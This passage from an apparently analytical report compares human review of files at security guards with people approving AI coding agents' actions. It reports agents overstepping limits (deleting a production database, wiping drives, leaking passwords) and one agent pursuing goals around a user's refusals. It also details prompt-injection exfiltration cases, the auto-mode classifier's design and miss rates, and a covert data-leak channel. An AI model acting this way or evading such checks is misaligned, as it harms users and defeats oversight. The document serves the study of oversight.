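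An office that only wants to measure a reviewer's normal performance should plant files rarely, though it may then wait a year for 20 results. If it also wants to keep her alert, it should plant them often and never stop. The second policy seems better where reviewers have time for it, because it improves the review as well as measuring it. The reviewer also learns about misses she would otherwise never discover. But at four minutes each, eleven planted files would take about 44 minutes a day to read properly, which is a lot for someone who already has too little time.

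#### Why text is harder to plant than a gun

A gun is dangerous in anyone's bag, but whether a time such as "06:40" is sensitive depends on what happened then. A knowledgeable reviewer has no reason to refuse a test file about an invented flight, but a file about a real flight would send a real secret to the low side if the blocking mechanism failed. Test writers will be tempted to avoid this problem by planting obvious errors, such as a paragraph still marked Secret. A reviewer could catch all of these and still miss the sentences that most need human judgement.

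Planted tests can also teach a reviewer to look for tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. At a guard, a colleague on the high side could do the equivalent by submitting a bad file through the usual channel, which would test the filters as well as the reviewer.

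The tests should include harmless files too. Otherwise, a guard reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing anything suspicious. The office would also have to count how often she refused files it knew were safe. The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also stopped bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles.

### Audits and limits on pace

In an audit after release, a specialist rereads some of the files that reviewers approved. If she finds the flight time in one of them that same evening, the air force can change its schedule and the intelligence service can warn its sources, but she cannot take the information back from anyone who has already read it.

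Audits are also a slow way to judge a reviewer, because most approved files are harmless. The invented office's careful reviewer lets about 20 bad files through in a year, and the skimmer about 166. Suppose an auditor rereads 1,000 randomly chosen releases from one of them, which takes about ten working days, and recognises every bad file. She would find no bad files 82 per cent of the time with the careful reviewer and 18 per cent of the time with the skimmer, so an audit with no findings is fairly weak evidence of good work. Unlike planted tests, though, audits find real mistakes, including kinds that no test writer thought of.

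An auditor should also sample the refused files, to find wrongful holds.

A daily quota, meaning a maximum number of files per reviewer, is meant to reduce haste. A reviewer who needs four minutes per file can read about 97 in a working day, so the office would need four reviewers for its 390 files. If it set the limit without hiring anyone, 293 files would be left unread each day. Senders would complain, and the office would soon raise the limit or exempt urgent files. A quota can give reviewers enough time only if the office hires more of them or sends them fewer files.

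Rotating reviewers addresses tiredness. The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Little is known about how their performance changes during a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical. The case for rotation is weaker still at a guard, where a file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Rotation can also do harm if it replaces someone who has followed the operation all morning with someone who has not.

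The guard could enforce a minimum reading time by disabling the approval button for a period that depends on the length of the file. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would have to wait two and a half minutes before approving a 600-word file. This would stop her from approving forty files in forty seconds, but it wouldn't make her read them. It would also slow down an expert who can properly judge a familiar report in ten seconds. The delay is most useful for showing how much time review takes. If the minimum times for a day's files add up to 16 hours, managers can't claim that one person is reading them all.

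### Releasing structured data automatically

The other way to give reviewers more time is to send them fewer files. The easiest files to remove from the queue are those in a format so strict that a filter can check everything in them.

Suppose 300 of the office's 390 daily files are position reports, each with a time, a latitude, a longitude and the number of a unit on an approved list. If the guard filters these reports and releases them automatically, the reviewer has 90 files left and more than four minutes for each. If all the bad files are among those 90, about 1 in 115 of the files she reviews is bad, instead of 1 in 500.

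The automatic channel could also leak data. If the coordinates have five decimal places, a Trojan horse could replace the last two digits of each with stolen data and move the reported position by no more than about 150 metres. The four replaced digits have 10,000 possible combinations, so each report could carry about 13 bits. At 300 reports a day, that is roughly 500 bytes, enough for a short paragraph. A human reviewer would not notice the change either. Rounding the coordinates to three decimal places would prevent this particular leak.

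Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. If a unit on the approved list begins a secret mission, its position reports still have the right format, and the guard will go on releasing them until somebody removes the unit from the list.

### Machine ranking at the State Department

Free text does not fit strict rules, but software can estimate how likely a document is to be sensitive. The best-documented American example is at the State Department. The department must review its classified diplomatic cables before they turn 25, when an executive order would otherwise declassify them automatically. Charlston, who ran the department's review programme, described the system in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). His staff reviewed more than 100,000 cables a year and expected more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

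The pilot began in October 2022. Data scientists trained a program on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared its results with human decisions about cables from 1997. The State Department (2024) explained in a presentation that the program gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means the cable can probably be declassified, and a score near 1 means it probably needs to stay secret. People review the cables that score in between.

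For the 1998 cables, reviewers first read a sample by hand, and the data scientists retrained the program on that sample to account for new topics and current sensitivities. The program then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It cleared 72,891, marked 1,427 for continued classification and left 47,218 undecided. Charlston estimated that this saved more than 60 per cent of the labour, counting the data scientists' time.

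According to Government Executive (2023), people reviewed the cables the program left undecided and a random subset of the others. Charlston wrote that they also confirmed every decision to keep a cable secret. The department therefore had people check every hold for mistakes, but they did not review most of the cables the program cleared.

#### How accurate the program was

Officials gave different figures for how often the program agreed with human reviewers in the 1997 test. Government Executive reported about 96 per cent, while FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* gave 97 to 99 per cent. An official told Federal News Network that some disagreements came from problems with the data rather than from the program's decisions.

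Agreement is a weak measure when few cables need protection. Of the 1998 cables on which the program reached a decision, it marked only 1.9 per cent for continued secrecy. A program that cleared every cable would have matched those decisions 98 per cent of the time.

Charlston's figures are more informative because they separate the two kinds of decision. In the 1997 test, the program was right 99.29 per cent of the time when it declassified a cable and 81.43 per cent of the time when it kept one secret. If these are shares of the program's own verdicts, and it did equally well on the 1998 cables, it wrongly cleared about 518 cables and correctly held about 1,162. That means it caught about 69 per cent of the sensitive cables on which it reached a decision.

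That estimate is rough because it leaves out the undecided cables, which people read, and counts every disagreement as the program's mistake, even though human reviewers also make mistakes. But it shows that a program can be right in more than 99 per cent of its clearances and still miss nearly a third of the sensitive documents it decides on. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage releasing a 25-year-old cable can do, which for most cables is probably far less than the damage from revealing tonight's flight.

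The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number people had to read by 80 per cent. The department was adapting the program to other files and building a system to monitor its performance. The department also planned to keep people involved, partly to notice when the subjects of the cables changed. In December 2024, the Office of the Historian (2024) reported wider efforts to use machine learning in declassification.

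#### What the machine's misses do to reviewers

A sensitive cable that the program clears probably looks much like a harmless one, so it is also hard for a person to catch. If the rough estimate is right, a reviewer who checks 1,000 of the cleared cables will come across about seven sensitive ones. She has to find them in a pile where sensitive cables are rare and the program has already judged every cable safe.

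An experiment with a robot suggests how this could affect her. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others saw boards that a robot had apparently checked first. Late in the task, those working alone found an average of 4.2 out of five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time searching, so a minimum reading time would not have revealed the difference.

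The program may also miss the same things as the reviewers whose decisions it learned from. If the reviewers of the 1995 cables failed to recognise a phrase about a warhead, the program learned to clear cables that contain it. In the formula for two reviewers, r would then be high between the program and the people who check it. The 1997 test would not reveal these errors, because it counted the program as correct whenever it repeated a human mistake. Charlston noted that the software drew attention to human inconsistencies and errors, but it can do so only where it disagrees with the human decision.

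The people who read the undecided cables get only the hard ones, which are ambiguous or involve another agency's secrets. If managers expect these reviewers to read at the old average speed, the reviewers will lose the time the program saved and start rushing again.

A guard that copied this system would need reliable past decisions to learn from. The State Department had years of them, made by people whose job was to review cables. A guard has its log of approvals, but if its reviewers have been approving files without reading them, a program trained on the log will learn to repeat those approvals. The program would also have no examples from an operation that had just begun.

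### The Kennedy files and later uses of AI

In March 2025, the Trump administration released more than 2,200 files, totaling over 63,000 pages, on the assassination of President Kennedy, according to Firstpost. In June, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told a technology conference that AI had helped decide which documents should stay classified. The Hill's *Gabbard* reported her saying that this was much faster than having people look at every page, as they had previously. Associated Press' *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work* described the AI as scanning documents before their possible declassification.

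Some of the files contained Social Security numbers, birth dates and birthplaces of people who were still alive, including former congressional staff. The Independent reported that the White House then offered those affected new numbers and free credit monitoring. It also reported that AI's part in the release was unclear, so we can't tell from its report whether software missed the numbers, people missed them or officials decided not to remove them. The mistake is still striking because even a simple filter can find Social Security numbers by their fixed format.

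An office can sometimes repair part of the harm from a wrongful release, as with the offer of new Social Security numbers, but a government cannot replace a birth date. Stewart and Landay (2026) reported in February, in *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, that Gabbard had since closed the task force that handled the declassification and moved its members to other work.

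American agencies are now extending AI to records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, most of which are not classified. 24tv.ua's *США хочуть доручити ШІ приховувати дані в державних документах*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post, describes a plan at Customs and Border Protection. Google's software would recommend passages to remove, and an employee would check the recommendations before the agency released the document. The agency expected to use the software for more than 10 per cent of requests by the end of September 2026.

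In this arrangement, careless approval leads to wrongful holds, because an employee who accepts every recommendation removes whatever the software marked, whether or not the law allows it. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warned that agencies might withhold even more information. To restore a wrongly removed passage, the employee has to read it, decide that it is safe and take responsibility for its release, while accepting the recommendation takes one click.

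## How people approve the actions of AI agents

The most direct measurements of careless approval come from research on people who use AI agents. Many coding agents, which write and change programs on the user's computer, ask permission before they act. In 2026, researchers showed people requests they should have refused and counted how many they refused. Nobody seems to have run such a test on guard reviewers.

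### What the user sees

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent's language model only produces text, so it writes out a proposed step, such as reading a file or running a command. Another program, the harness, carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. A session may run to hundreds of steps, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), and the agent acts with all of the user's privileges on the machine.

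The permission prompt appears after the model proposes a step and before the harness carries it out. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, "npm test", and asks whether to proceed. The user can allow the command, allow it and all later commands that begin the same way, allow it and hand later decisions to an automatic check, or refuse it.

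Three of the four answers run the command, and two of those also spare the user future prompts. The guards described earlier have no button that releases every later file of the same kind. Anthropic also lets users switch modes with a keystroke, for example to one that accepts file edits without asking, or bypass the prompts altogether by starting the program with a special option.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

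Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people with an automatic classifier, a program that checks whether each proposed action is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

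The testers refused 143 of the commands they reviewed, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands in that review, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

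Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. Adding the human decisions to the classifier's therefore raises the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

People added little to the classifier mainly because they caught few of the commands that should have been refused. Even if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused only 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16 instead of 6, and the two together would have caught only 90.5 per cent. These figures are for people who answer every prompt, and someone who saw only a few difficult requests a day might do better.

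Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent for commands that appeared early to about 5 per cent for those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is a likely cause, since a tester's understanding of commands should not get worse within one session. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. If hasty testers were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, that would explain some of the drop.

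Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from their normal work, trusted the agent, or failed to understand the commands.

In ordinary use, people reject about 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Someone who rejected 3 per cent of all prompts at random would also reject 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. The early testers rejected a much larger share of the dangerous prompts, but after 50 prompts their rate was only slightly above 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the testers were not ordinary users, but it suggests that late in a session they were hardly reading the commands.

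The study had enough testers that chance is a minor concern, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 12 to 16 per cent. The study's design is a greater concern because Anthropic had an interest in the result. It ran the study on its own product and published it in the article that announced automatic checking as the default for several subscription plans.

The testers also worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so they might reasonably have assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. A developer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

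Each person saw only one planted command, so the results also can't show whether about 14 per cent of people are reliably careful or nearly everyone is careful about 14 per cent of the time. An employer could deal with the first case by choosing better reviewers, but not the second. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have caught them all. Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms separately.

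In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the classifier had still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

### Two smaller experiments

People refused far more often in two experiments unconnected with Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required.

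Their answers varied widely by action. Only 21 per cent let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 35 per cent let it read private messages, but 88 per cent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but some people may have been glad of it, so not every approval of overreach was careless. The result weakens an assumption behind Purple Penelope's confirmation box, that a request users had not made would surprise them, because such a request may simply look helpful.

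*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

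Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 per cent. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but put the consequence in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests.

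Approval of safe requests fell only from 91.7 per cent with the ordinary prompt to 85.8 per cent with the fourth display. If each group's answers are treated as those of a single reviewer, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the threshold (c) falls from about 0.75 to 0.2. Better information therefore seems to have made people both more suspicious and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The benefit of the single statement over the log is less certain, because the range of plausible values included no effect. The analysis was also exploratory, with only 20 people per display.

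| Experiment | People who answered | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The gap is probably due in part to bad requests being rarer in Anthropic's study. They made up half of the requests in one small experiment and more than a third in the other, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had seen at least 50 ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. But the tasks also differed, since people in the small experiments only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands. People who use agents at work probably see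 a share of bad requests much closer to that in Anthropic's study.

### Habit or harmless requests

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

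This figure, like a guard reviewer's approval rate, can't distinguish between the two explanations, because careful and careless users approve almost the same share of prompts when dangerous ones are rare.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to refuse some of the agent's requests. This does not mean they should reject commands at a similar rate. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, but there is usually little to disagree with in a command such as "npm test".

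Users also create standing permissions so that the agent stops asking, which is stronger evidence of impatience. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad. A rule that permits every command starting with "python", for instance, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

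Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The 97 per cent approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt, so it understates how much runs without anyone reading it first.

Giving up prompts can be sensible, however. A developer may run the agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, or prefer to watch the work as a whole. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention from single commands to signs of trouble. This kind of supervision can catch a mistake that unfolds over many steps, but a single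 command can delete a database before the user has time to interrupt.

Both explanations are probably right. Most prompts are harmless, so approving them by habit rarely causes problems, but the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people also approve dangerous prompts by habit.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

To study what happens when such actions go wrong, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

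Agents have wiped whole drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. Another 29 per cent took users substantial effort to recover from, and the remaining 31 per cent were easy to recover from.

The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports belong to both groups.

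One approval prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file setup.py, which the prompt does not show. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked a user to approve a long chain of commands just to replace one word in a file. Someone could read either request carefully and still approve it without knowing what it would do.

These reports are therefore better evidence about missing and uninformative prompts than about people who ignore clear ones. A user who clicked "yes" without reading may not mention it when complaining about the agent. The reports also don't show how common the damage is, since people are more likely to write about a lost drive than about an uneventful day. In many cases the model or the harness was also at fault, so better human review would have been only one way to prevent them.

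### How practitioners describe their decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

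One interviewee said that reading prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. A third said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they decided not to read anything and only to test the result. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system that learns from past clicks could wrongly treat them as a preference.

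Practitioners also reported checking some requests more carefully than others, with 76.6 per cent doing so when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrative control of the machine. One interviewee questioned a request to delete an entire drive and preferred to do any necessary deletion personally.

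If people do behave this way, their overall approval rate is weak evidence of how they treat the most dangerous requests. But 70.1 per cent of respondents also said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6 per cent detection rate in Anthropic's experiment. The respondents were different people from those in the experiment. They were recruited through professional contacts and social media, and may have been unusually interested in the subject. They may also have described their intentions more accurately than their behaviour.

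Yan's results give another reason to doubt such self-assessments. Participants who set general rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, but they reported feeling no less in control.

### The agent's user and the guard's reviewer

A guard reviewer ideally has no stake in whether a particular file goes out, but an agent's user has chosen the task, wants it finished and must wait while an approval prompt is open. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight is harder when the user has to pursue a goal and judge the safety of each step at the same time. The user is therefore more like the analyst who approves her own flood warning, or SIGMA's users, who confirmed their own transfers, than like a separate reviewer.

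The user has one advantage, because she knows what she asked for and can recognise an action that does not belong to the task. The advantage is smaller when the agent chooses its own methods, because she may not know which commands the task requires.

Guard reviewers need a clearance, but anyone with an account can approve an agent's actions, whether or not they understand them. The testers' low detection rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for cleared staff. But clearance mainly establishes that a person is trustworthy, and a trustworthy reviewer can get used to harmless files as easily as a developer gets used to harmless commands.

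A guard reviewer is also personally accountable for each release, while an agent's user may answer to an employer or to nobody. Accountability seems to have some effect, since 30.8 per cent of the practitioners surveyed said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers faced few consequences for a wrong answer, which is another reason to expect a guard reviewer to do better than 13.6 per cent, though by how much is unknown.

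The two jobs differ most in who suffers from a mistake. If an agent deletes a user's files, the user bears the loss and usually finds out. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 83 per cent of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately. A guard reviewer may never hear of a wrongful release, and so cannot learn from mistakes as the user can.

Leaks differ from other harms because the user may not notice them. In 8 per cent of those reports the affected user never did, typically because an attacker had silently taken passwords or keys. The parallel with guard reviewers is strongest when an agent asks to send data outside an organisation, because its user then faces nearly the same problem. The harm may fall on customers or colleagues, nobody may report it, and no one can make the recipient forget what they have read.

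The case for reading an action before approving it is weaker when the user can undo the change. A developer who keeps old versions of her code can approve an edit unread, check the result later and restore the earlier version if necessary. In the survey, 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Approving such an edit unread is still rubber-stamping, but it may be a reasonable use of her time. It is never reasonable to approve the release of a secret file unread, because the release cannot be undone.

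Both kinds of reviewer are short of time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the most effective display. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes. A page of prose takes longer to review than a one-line command, so these times do not apply to a guard.

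A file that a guard reviewer refuses stays on the high side, but an agent that is refused a step may look for another way to reach the same goal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses a step may therefore have to keep watching in case the agent reaches the same result another way.

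## Replacing some approvals of AI agent actions

If most permission prompts are for harmless commands, an agent could run those without asking and save the user's attention for the rest. Something other than the user then has to decide which commands are harmless, or limit the damage a harmful one can do. Designers have also tried asking the user to approve a plan or a consequence instead of a line of code.

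### Automatic checking in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. As Anthropic describes it, tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps old versions of code. A language model called the transcript classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

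The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material and can overturn the result. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a dangerous command sound reasonable, or the files and web pages it has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", for example, it may have looked up that ID or invented it, and the classifier can't check which.

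By default, auto mode has more than twenty rules that block actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or running code from an outside source. The user can authorise some of these actions, but the request has to cover the action itself. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This stricter rule is the part of Claude Code most like a guard, because it treats data leaving the organisation as a separate kind of risk.

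After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the session returns to manual approval. If nobody is at the screen, the program stops instead. Prompts that appear only after repeated blocks are probably much more likely than ordinary ones to concern a real problem, which should help with the low-prevalence effect.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on three sets of actions.

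| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

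In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert invented attacks into records of real coding work. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12 per cent of these attacks before the company strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic, so the company had not simply tuned it to known examples.

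A test by another company, Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence that the classifier works. None of its 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even with the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

### Harm in ordinary sessions

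Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

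Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The flagging could also have created the difference. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the monitoring flags all of them. If it also flags 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless automatic ones, serious harm appears in 6.3 per cent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of flagged automatic ones, even though the amount of harm is the same. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because it compared people and the classifier on the same commands.

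Willison's objection about the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that the classifier missed becomes more serious over time. If an agent tried one such command a week, about six a year would get past the classifier, compared with about 45 past the testers. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. Installing a software package is routine, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious one when a project's own instructions call for it.

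Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object more broadly that using one language model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the checker too. Keeping files and web pages away from the classifier only partly answers this objection. They also point out that none of the 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, which weakens that argument from industry practice but does not prove that the decision was right.

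Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems an organisation depends on. To follow this advice, a user has to recognise such a change before the agent makes it, while working in a mode designed to run without interruptions. Many users will not have chosen this mode, because by November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

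### Limiting what the agent can reach

Some approvals become unnecessary if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Suppose the developer whose program keeps crashing gives the agent a copy of it on a separate machine, with no stored passwords and no network connection. The agent can run any command there, and the worst result is a ruined copy. An isolated high-side network works on the same principle, since it has no outside connection for data to leak through.

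Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 let users set such limits and 15 asked for approval of individual actions. The main objection to the limits is inconvenience. According to Anthropic, isolation takes a lot of maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. If the agent has to download a library, the developer must open a connection and decide what may pass through it, which is the problem that guards were built to solve.

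Limits also tend to loosen, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and the products have no systematic way to revoke permissions. In a July 2025 accident, Replit's agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, partly because recent models have proved so good at finding ways through firewalls. Removing passwords from the machine is therefore safer than leaving them there and relying on a firewall to contain the agent.

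### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

Another way to reduce prompts is to ask only when a mistake would be serious or permanent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The designer sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

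In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose twelve classes of action for agents at banks and similar firms. Drafting an email is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. They rank reading data among the safest classes, but warn that it can be considerably riskier when the data is sensitive.

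Knowing the type of action is often not enough to tell whether the action is safe. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup, so Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Sending code to a server may be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the server's contents. Auto mode therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

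Software can also put an action in the wrong class. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting things. Yan then simulated a rule against each kind of action. Because of the model's mistakes, the rules let through 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4 per cent of the tools they should have let through.

Asking people for approval less often did not make them stricter in Yan's experiment with the simulated day of email, travel and shopping. For one group of 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the 59.6 per cent blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. Seven of the group's ten prompts should have been refused,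 so the rarity of bad requests can't explain its misses.

Another 35 people set general rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts for most decisions. They approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who answered every prompt.

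Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't establish this. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, and participants' own rules affected which prompts they saw. All the groups also spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too short for much fatigue. Cutting the number of prompts might help more in a session that would otherwise have hundreds.

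### Approving a plan or a finished result

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. The user then makes one decision instead of dozens of small ones, and the plan describes the work in terms the user is more likely to understand. Users reject plans far more often than commands, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often they catch a dangerous plan.

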